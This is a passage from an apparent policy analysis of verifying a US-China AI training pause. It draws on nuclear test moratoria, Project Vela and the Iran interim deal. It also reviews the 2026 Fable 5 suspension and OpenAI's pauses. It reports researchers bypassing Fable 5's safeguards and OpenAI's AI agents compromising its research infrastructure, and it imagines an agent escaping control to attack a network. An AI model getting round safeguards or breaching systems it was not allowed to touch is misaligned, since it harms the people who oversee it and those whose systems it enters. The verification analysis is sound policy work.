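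Trump's reluctance is an example of a general problem in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, rivals keep arming even though an agreement would save them money. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in competition between the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

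The trade-off is harsher for some weapons than for others. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with fermenters. Silos are large, stay in one place and look different from civilian buildings, so a rival can count them without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines one may see valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

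AI data centres have features of both. Large ones are easy to find, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might need data on how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Inspectors could also use this data to learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

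The harm from exposed secrets would add to the monitoring costs in Gan's model. If it doubled the total cost, cooperation would be impossible from the first day of the 36-month pause he models.

A complete stop might expose less than a limit on the size of training runs, because inspectors who only have to confirm that chips are off do not need to know how a company trains its models. But the chip register would still reveal how much compute each country has and where it is. Inspectors would also still remember what they had seen once the pause ended, so a government's loss of secrecy would outlast the six months of assurance it got in return.

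### Can better verification make the problem worse?

The article in War on the Rocks considers a less demanding agreement than a pause. The United States and China could both keep developing AI, but each would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, which would give both warning of the other's progress. The article's main claim is that even under this agreement, improving one part of verification can make another part worse.

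Suppose China gets better AI tools for analysing the records it receives from American data centres. The tools make a hidden training run easier to find, but they also help China work out how often an American company runs experiments and how reliable its hardware is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, the same records might show when the company will finish its next model. The United States responds by sharing less, which leaves China less certain that the Americans are complying. Critics in Beijing then use the uncertainty to demand more access.

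Governments would also have to consider that an AI system in 2029 could extract much more information from a record that seems harmless in 2026, and that they cannot take back data they have already handed over.

War on the Rocks recommends "filterability", which means that a verification system would let inspectors learn whether a country had broken the rules while keeping other information from them. The inspected country could check what the system had collected, stored and passed on. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is possible for AI data centres when the other party is a determined state. It also doesn't measure how strong these feedback effects are, so the cycle is a plausible danger that negotiators should plan for, but it doesn't prove that better tools will fail.

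The concern about access has some historical support. Disagreement over on-site inspections helped prevent a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, as *What did short nuclear freezes leave behind?* explains.

The article adds that monitoring cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If the leading country believes a large enough lead would give it a permanent advantage, it has no reason to warn its rival, however much trust a short pause has built.

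### Do AI secrets leak anyway?

Supporters of whole-lab inspection reply that rivals can already steal most of what inspectors would see. AI Frontiers notes that researchers often change companies, publish their work and share breakthroughs on internal messaging systems, and that spies could get into a company through its hardware suppliers. It predicts that a country racing at full speed would soon lose its methods to its rival, even if it let no inspectors in.

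If that is right, inspection is a small burden and rivals hardly need to trust each other. AI Frontiers says a deal would not need goodwill, because advanced AI could be dangerous wherever it is developed, which gives each country a selfish reason to check on the other. If one country refused or later expelled inspectors, the other could slow its progress with export controls, cyberattacks on its training runs or sabotage of important suppliers.

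This reply is most convincing about training methods, which many people know and can describe. It is weaker about the military and industrial information discussed in War on the Rocks as a concern, such as which data centres serve intelligence agencies. Stealing secrets is also slow and uncertain, whereas an inspector with access to a company's records could look up what they needed.

The proposed penalties make this worse. A country planning to sabotage its rival's suppliers could use inspections to find the bottlenecks. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that governments will refuse access because it would show a rival where to attack if relations broke down.

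Inspection could still reduce the amount of trust a halt needs, because neither government would have to rely on the other's word about anything inspectors could check. Small clusters and secret research teams would remain hard to find, so each side would still need some confidence in the other's intentions.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not announced any work on verifying limits to AI development.

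The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue of this series in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American, as China's Commerce Ministry confirmed in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The brief Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) did not answer either question.

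In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian expected China and the US to use their November talks to discuss what makes a risk serious, which incidents to report and how soon. It also said there should be consequences for failing to report. To apply them, each government would need a way to discover incidents the other had hidden, so this is the agenda item closest to verification. But it concerns accidents, and a country could report all of them while still training models as fast as it liked.

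Describing the American aims on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could later help inspectors judge whether a new model broke an agreed limit, but for now neither government would have to let the other test anything.

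Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

The meeting produced two further claims of agreement, both vague. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details about their content or timing. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks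 included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. As of 2 December, neither government is known to have published a result.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold AI safety talks with China. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

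The incident channel could still provide a modest test of trust without a pause. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, which then breaks into a Chinese computer network. If Washington reported this before Beijing noticed, it would be admitting an embarrassing failure and giving China information it might not have found. An unreliable government would be more likely to stay silent and hope that nobody traced the attack. The other side could check such reports against its own network records, and a few honest ones might be better evidence of reliability than a six-month pause that neither government was tempted to break.

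## What did short nuclear freezes leave behind?

Three nuclear freezes left behind detection networks and inspection routines, and each was followed by a stronger agreement within five years. But governments wanted an agreement before each freeze began, so it is hard to know how much the freezes contributed. The tools that did not depend on a rival's continued permission lasted longest.

The first freeze was a halt to nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from 1958 to 1961, initially set for one year. The second was an American halt to testing that began in 1992, initially set for nine months. The third was an interim deal with Iran in November 2013, initially set for six months. All three lasted much longer than their initial terms.

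### A test moratorium without inspectors

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular, and both superpowers were discussing a ban. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and set up controls later. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Soviet officials argued that inspections without a prior treaty would only help American spies. The United States wanted the controls first, because it thought a closed society could test in secret.

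On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to start one. President Dwight Eisenhower was annoyed by the timing but proposed that scientists from both sides study whether anyone could detect cheating. The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

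The scientists agreed that explosions in the air or sea would be easy to detect. Underground explosions were harder, because the only sign detectable from far away is a tremor that can look like an earthquake. The scientists had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT).

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world, while two American physicists calculated that a reliable system would need about 650. The conference recommended a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships. The system's designer expected it to identify 90% of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the remaining earthquakes. The Soviets estimated there would be 20 of these a year, and the Americans estimated 100.

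The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviets also stopped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then rushed to test as much as they could before the deadline. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs after the deadline, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower chose to overlook them (McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*).

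Nobody had built any of the monitoring posts, and no treaty bound the parties. Each country relied on its own instruments and spies. The moratorium still held for two years and ten months, through a change of American president. In April 1961, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets had probably not tested in secret, because getting caught would have done them too much political damage. This partly supports the claim in *Why might a short pause hold when a long one would not?* that rivals can keep a pause with weak verification.

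American officials became more afraid of cheating as the moratorium went on, even though they had no evidence of it. In May 1961, a White House aide argued that the main military reason to resume testing was the growing risk of secret Soviet tests. Relations then worsened over Berlin. After a hostile summit with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in June, President John F. Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was how to end the talks so that the Soviets would seem to be at fault.

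The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb two days later, and in October it tested the largest bomb ever, at about 58 megatons. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. The American laboratories were less ready, because Washington had not even let them buy cable in case it looked like preparation for a test. An AI company could use a pause in the same way as the Soviets, by planning its next training run without starting it.

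### Project Vela

The moratorium's most useful legacy was a large programme of earthquake research, which began because American scientists had lost confidence in the Geneva plan. The United States had used its last tests before the deadline partly to see how well seismographs could tell explosions from earthquakes, and the results were disappointing. In January 1959, American diplomats told the Soviets that the proposed system would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons, instead of five.

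A second problem soon followed when Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb inside a big enough underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. This is called decoupling. The Soviet delegates were outraged, and asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to cheat.

In March 1959, a White House panel led by Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year to improve seismology, which had been getting about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Defense Department started the work on 2 September 1959, ten months into the moratorium, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The work became Project Vela.

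Eisenhower announced a major expansion of the programme in May 1960 to support the negotiations. Bates reported in *Vela Uniform* that spending on the underground part rose from $10 million in one fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next. Spending on seismology totalled $202 million before 1970.

Much of this money paid for a worldwide network of identical seismographs. Technicians installed the first one in 1961 and had 52 working a year later, according to *Seismograph Diplomacy*. The United States presented the network as basic science and did not fully disclose its surveillance purpose to the host countries. At its peak in the early 1970s, the network had about 115 stations across most of the non-communist world, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*. Its records also helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics.

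The network arrived too late to help the moratorium. Six of its stations picked up the first Soviet underground nuclear test on 11 October 1961, about six weeks after the moratorium collapsed.

The moratorium even held back some of the research. Vela's scientists wanted to set off small nuclear explosions and measure the tremors, but the Soviets feared that the Americans would use the explosions to develop weapons. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, and the explosions did not take place. By June 1960, the Soviet government had also disowned what its scientists said at a meeting on joint research and denied that it planned to take part in a coordinated programme, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

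After testing resumed, an explosion in New Mexico in December 1961 gave American scientists their first clear evidence that equally powerful bombs cause different tremors in different places. This was important because the negotiators had been discussing a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75. To work out what size of bomb that meant, American experts used a formula based on explosions in Nevada:

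*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons, more than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Later data from the main Soviet test site gave a different relationship:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*.

There, a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons, so the proposed limit would have been nearly eight times stricter on the Soviets than American officials believed.

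Other early estimates were too pessimistic. In 1959, the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, the number had turned out to be about zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that seismologists could do what Washington had wanted in 1963 by the late 1960s, and attribute the great improvements mainly to monitoring real underground tests after 1963, not to the earlier negotiations.

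The bad news therefore came within about two months of the moratorium's start, and correcting it took most of a decade. During a six-month AI pause, the first serious tests of verification might likewise reveal gaps that engineers could close only after the pause ended, and both governments might leave the pause less confident than they entered it.

The moratorium probably did not cause Project Vela. According to the National Academies, the panel behind the programme was appointed at the State Department's request because of the test-ban negotiations. Those negotiations had begun with the Geneva experts, before anyone stopped testing. The United States also wanted to learn about Soviet weapons whether or not there was a treaty, which helps explain why funding continued after 1961. The moratorium probably made the work more urgent, as McDonnell suggests, but the wish for a test ban was the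 more important cause.

### Three inspections or seven

The collapse made Kennedy unwilling to accept another uninspected moratorium. In a March 1962 speech, he rejected the idea partly because scientists could not be expected to keep preparing tests that might never happen, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The President's Speech*. In January 1963, he repeated in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* that the United States had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium". He still wanted a treaty, so the failed moratorium had discredited unverified pauses more than a test ban.

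By then, the main dispute was how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960, the Soviets had offered three inspections and the Americans had suggested 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961. Khrushchev revived it in a letter to Kennedy in December 1962, but would allow at most two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

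Project Vela helped narrow the gap. Better earthquake records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 each year, rather than 100. Scientists expected only 10 to 15 events of that size to remain unidentified. The Americans reduced their request to eight to ten inspections, and then to seven.

The Soviets did not change their position. In January 1963 the American negotiator William Foster complained that they had never accepted more than three inspections, while the United States had halved its demand (the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*). The two sides also disputed whether another American negotiator had privately suggested two to four inspections. Foster denied it in March, according to the U.S. State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*.

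The figures of three and seven inspections a year were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and War on the Rocks points out that neither came from a seismologist. Vela's research had removed most of the original difference of 17 inspections, but more seismology could not make Khrushchev accept four more foreign visits a year.

On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators in Moscow that he would allow no inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The two delegations immediately offered to settle for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspections. The treaty took ten days to negotiate and came into force on 10 October, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The treaty did not mention verification, because each country could detect those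 tests from outside.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, or about one a week. A government negotiating an AI halt might similarly ban training in the giant data centres that satellites can see but leave out smaller clusters and research.

The treaty also protected funding for detection better than the moratorium had. The American military chiefs agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, one of which was that the United States improve its ability to detect violations. Kennedy accepted the conditions, though he also had to promise the chiefs an extensive programme of underground tests.

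### The nine-month moratorium of 1992

By 1992, the United States could stop nuclear testing without first developing a way to monitor Russia. It had recorded Soviet underground tests for three decades. In 1988, scientists from both countries had also measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Amodo cites that experiment and Project Vela as models for AI verification. Both countries were still testing in 1988, so rivals can sometimes gain access to each other's most secret sites without a freeze.

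Before the United States suspended nuclear testing, Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests and France had announced a halt of its own, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021). In August 1992, the US Senate voted 68 to 26 to suspend testing for nine months, despite objections from President George H. W. Bush, the Los Angeles Times reported in *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. Bush signed the law in October.

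The nine months were the first stage. After that, the government could carry out up to 15 tests to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons. All American testing would end after 30 September 1996, unless another country tested after that date. In the version the Senate passed in August, this exception covered only the former Soviet states, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. The law also called on the government to seek a comprehensive test ban.

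The government never used its 15 tests. In July 1993, President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium by 15 months, and Boris Yeltsin promised that Russia would keep its own as long as the other nuclear powers kept theirs (Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests*). In January 1995, Clinton extended it again until a test-ban treaty came into force, provided that countries signed one by the end of September 1996.

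The moratorium survived even though other countries continued or planned nuclear tests. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists a Chinese test in May 1995, China's fourth since September 1992, and France's announcement the next month of eight tests of its own. The United States could be patient because it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and had less to learn from another one. A leading AI company has no similar reason to think its next training run would teach it little.

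Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994, and the United Nations adopted it in September 1996. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, Moniz (2022) calls the 1992 law the foundation for the treaty. According to the Congressional Record, the White House warned the Senate in 1996 that a proposal to allow further tests could delay or derail the negotiations.

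Those officials may be right that the moratorium helped, but the political will for a moratorium and a treaty existed before either one. The end of the Cold War had made testing seem less necessary in several countries at once, and the same Congress that stopped the tests had asked for the treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network exists anyway, and began partial operation in 1995, before the treaty was finished. It includes 170 seismic stations, instruments that pick up the sound of explosions in the sea and air, and instruments that collect radioactive particles. By 2025 its managers had certified more than 300 of the 337 planned facilities.

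Richards and Zavales compare this network to the one that experts designed for Geneva in 1960, which also had 170 stations. The new network's 50 main stations alone can detect weaker events than anyone expected the whole Geneva system to detect.

On-site inspections have made less progress. The treaty allows them only after it comes into force, so inspectors have practised in exercises but have never investigated a real suspicious event. By contrast, a country that hosts a seismograph risks few secrets, and the station collects data without any country having to accuse another.

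Even successful verification tools need steady funding. During the moratorium, most of the Defense Department's remaining seismic research money went to developing a data centre for the network. By 1997, the government planned to spend $20.3 million on such systems but only $8.8 million on outside research, a level the National Research Council described as a major decrease. Vela's seismic budget had also fallen after the programme's early years, from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975.

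The moratorium has recently come under pressure. In October 2025, President Donald Trump said he had ordered the US military to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026, an American official accused China of carrying out a small secret test in June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China denied this. The monitoring network had recorded two tiny tremors on the day of the alleged test, but they were too weak for its scientists to determine the cause.

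That dispute involves much smaller explosions than those that worried negotiators in 1960. The network has made large tests very hard to hide, but governments can still disagree about the smallest ones, and without on-site inspections they have no agreed way to settle the matter.

### The interim deal with Iran

The 2013 deal with Iran is the closest of the three to the short AI pause that supporters have in mind, because it had a six-month term and strict inspections from the start. Iran was enriching uranium, which can fuel a power plant or, if enriched further, a bomb. It agreed with six world powers to stop expanding its enrichment program in return for limited sanctions relief.

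The deal, the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit Iran's two enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, every day to check surveillance records. They also gained access to uranium mines and mills and to the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium (IAEA, 2014). Some of this was "managed access", which lets the host protect sensitive information that inspectors do not need.

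The governments could arrange this quickly because the IAEA already had experienced inspectors. Iran's basic safeguards agreement with the agency dated from 1974. The freeze expanded a working system, whereas governments pausing AI in 2026 would have to create one.

The six months began in January 2014. The parties extended the deal that July and again in November, because they had not finished negotiating a permanent one. According to the Arms Control Association's *One Year Later*, after a year Iran was still enriching with about 10,200 centrifuges, had not installed any more, and still gave inspectors daily access. The final agreement, reached in July 2015, limited Iran's nuclear work for ten years or more, and the UN Security Council asked the IAEA to report regularly on whether Iran was complying.

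Iran showed political will before the freeze. The Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013) noted that Iran had almost stopped installing centrifuges in the preceding months and interpreted this as a political decision to pause. Iran separately promised the IAEA more information and access on 11 November, about two weeks before the interim deal (IAEA, 2013).

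But the daily visits began only with the interim deal, and Iran had no obvious reason to allow them without something in return. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that a freeze can produce access that governments would not otherwise grant. It supports the conclusion of *Which of these tools need a pause to be built?* that consent to inspections is what a pause is most likely to add.

That consent did not last. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions by November. Inspections continued, and the IAEA reported in November 2018 that Iran was still enriching uranium within its plan. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, ended the extra access in February 2021, and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022.

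Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. By November, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stock of enriched uranium for five months. The agency still had records of what Iran owned before the attack, but these became less useful every month. A register of AI chips would also become less useful if nobody updated it.

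The bombed sites included Natanz and Fordow, the plants that inspectors had once visited daily. Their locations had been public for years, so the attackers did not need inspectors to find them. Still, a government deciding whether to let foreigners into its AI data centres may remember that Iran let inspectors into its nuclear plants and that those plants were later bombed.

### Freezes that led nowhere

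These three cases make freezes look more productive than they probably are. People remember the 1958 moratorium partly because a treaty followed, and few people would remember the interim deal with Iran if the talks had failed in 2014.

In the "Leap Day" deal of 29 February 2012, North Korea agreed to stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at its main site, and to let inspectors return. In exchange, the United States would provide food aid. About two weeks later, North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite on a long-range rocket, and the deal collapsed before any inspectors arrived.

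McDonnell tries to avoid this bias by studying failures as well as successes. One failure he studies is Open Skies, Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviets rejected it within two weeks. He finds that cooperation is more likely to last when neither side expects to gain an advantage, leaders think long term, and cheating is hard to hide.

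There are too few cases, and they were chosen for what happened afterwards, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a short freeze leads to a stronger agreement. They can show only that it is possible and what advantages the governments had when it happened.

### How AI differs

A bomb of a given size shook the ground as much in 1990 as it did in 1960, so each year of data seismologists collected made cheating harder. In AI, however, a fixed limit on computing power gets weaker as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will fall by a factor of more than 6,000 in the eight years or so that seismologists needed.

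In 1992, Congress could stop nuclear testing by refusing to pay for it, and the Congressional Record shows that the amendment restricted government spending. Private companies pay for most frontier AI training, so a government would have to ban it and then check that the companies complied. An AI researcher bored by a pause could also move to a company in a country that had not joined, whereas bomb designers could not take their work to a competitor.

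Finally, a nuclear test site has few other uses, while AI chips serve millions of customers. Iran's centrifuges are a better comparison, because the same machines can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. Under the interim deal many of them kept running, and inspectors measured samples to check that Iran was not enriching its uranium too far. Nobody has an equally simple test of whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. Iran also had about 20,000 centrifuges, mostly at two plants, whereas data centres around the world held about 20 million AI chips by July 2026.

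None of the freezes involved rivals inspecting each other. The test moratoriums had no inspectors, and Iran could not inspect the countries it was negotiating with. American and Russian inspectors have counted each other's nuclear warheads, but under arms-control treaties, not during a short freeze. The three freezes therefore offer no direct evidence of how mutual inspections would work in an American-Chinese pause.

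| | Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | US moratorium from 1992 | Interim deal with Iran, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planned length | One year | Nine months | Six months |
| Actual length | Two years and ten months | More than 30 years | About two years, until the 2015 agreement took effect |
| How verified | Each side's own instruments and spies | Existing seismographs and intelligence | Daily IAEA visits to two plants, and access to workshops and mines |
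| Built during it | Start of Project Vela and plans for a seismograph network | Prototype data centre and first parts of the treaty's monitoring network | Wider access and a routine of daily checks |
| What survived | Project Vela and its network, but distrust of unverified pauses | The monitoring network, without on-site inspections | Extra access until 2021, then increasingly outdated records |
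| Stronger agreement | 1963 treaty, which left out underground tests | 1996 treaty, still not in force | 2015 agreement, which the United States left in 2018 |
| Did the freeze cause the capacity? | Probably only speeded it up | Mostly not, since the main tools already existed | Partly: political will came first, but daily access came with the freeze |

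## What did the AI pauses of 2026 leave behind?

The AI pauses of 2026 left companies with better security and monitoring, and gave outsiders slightly more access to those companies. They left little that would help a government enforce a halt on an unwilling company or country, such as compute records held outside the companies or a clear legal power to stop training.

One of these pauses was an American government order to a single company, and in the others a company stopped some of its own work. None was an agreement between rivals, so they can't show whether a rival would keep a shared pause or admit inspectors. They do show what companies build when they pause work, though most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from the companies.

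Most of the training that stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

| | Fable 5 suspension, June | OpenAI's summer pause | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Use of two finished models | RL training of its latest models intended for release | RL training and internal use of its frontier models |
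| How long | 18 days | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | 11 days |
| Who decided | US Commerce Department | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who could check | Anyone who tried to use Fable 5 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What remained | A better filter, promises of early government testing and a disputed legal precedent | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a rule for stopping suspicious work | Software patches, tighter network limits and better shutdown systems |

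### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

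The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two conflicting accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a serious flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the company obeyed the order but objected that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Of the pauses described here, this is the only one that a government imposed on an unwilling company.

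The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers got it back the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, tested the safeguards before and after the change. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to keep foreign nationals out, as the order had required.

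The order stopped people from using finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop building new ones. It was also unusually easy to verify, because any customer could see that Fable 5 was no longer available. Governments would have no such simple test for a halt to training, because a model still in training has no customers.

Anthropic made four commitments to the US government when the suspension ended:

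- Before releasing a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will let officials test the model and its safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards.
- It will provide staff and compute for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

The first of the four commitments gives outsiders real access, but only to models close to release. None of the four covers data centres or records of training runs. Anthropic also says the commitments partly reflect nearly two years of earlier work with the government. The suspension may have sped up this cooperation without causing it, much as the 1958 test moratorium probably did with Project Vela.

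Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch, so the suspension did not cause the main transfer of staff.

### Could the same power stop a training run?

For enforcement, the most important legacy of the Fable 5 suspension is legal. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such notices take effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

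Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had disabled both models by midnight. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A government that discovered a forbidden training run would want to act this quickly.

However, it is doubtful that the law allowed the order. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service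 outside these rules.

The government could reply that foreign users might copy the model's abilities through distillation. The essay calls this reply weak because the same rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In Legion Legaltech v. United States, filed on 23 June, the plaintiff also argued that using a model is not a release. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 a week later.

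Even if the courts accepted the government's reading, it would not give officials a general power to stop training. A company does not export anything by training a model in Texas. BIS could try to keep foreign employees away from the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest use of export controls on AI. That would badly disrupt a company with many foreign researchers, but its American staff could keep working. In November, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to halt frontier development temporarily, which the Fable 5 order had not established.

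*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that export controls work only at physical chokepoints, where officials can track goods by serial number. The argument is an objection to export controls on software, but it also supports the case for a chip register.

The order may have changed how companies respond to informal government pressure. Axios reported that in late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers because the government had asked it to. OpenAI may have feared receiving a similar letter, or it may have agreed that the model needed a cautious release. Officials obtained the delay without using any legal power, but such requests work only while companies are willing to comply.

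### OpenAI's summer pause

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down its training container service, which runs programs in separate compartments, after finding that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet.

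On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), disclosing a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for release, without giving the dates. OpenAI's largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

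OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The large run was for future versions of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the first version six days after the restart and said it came from the company's largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but a much more capable model still reached the market.

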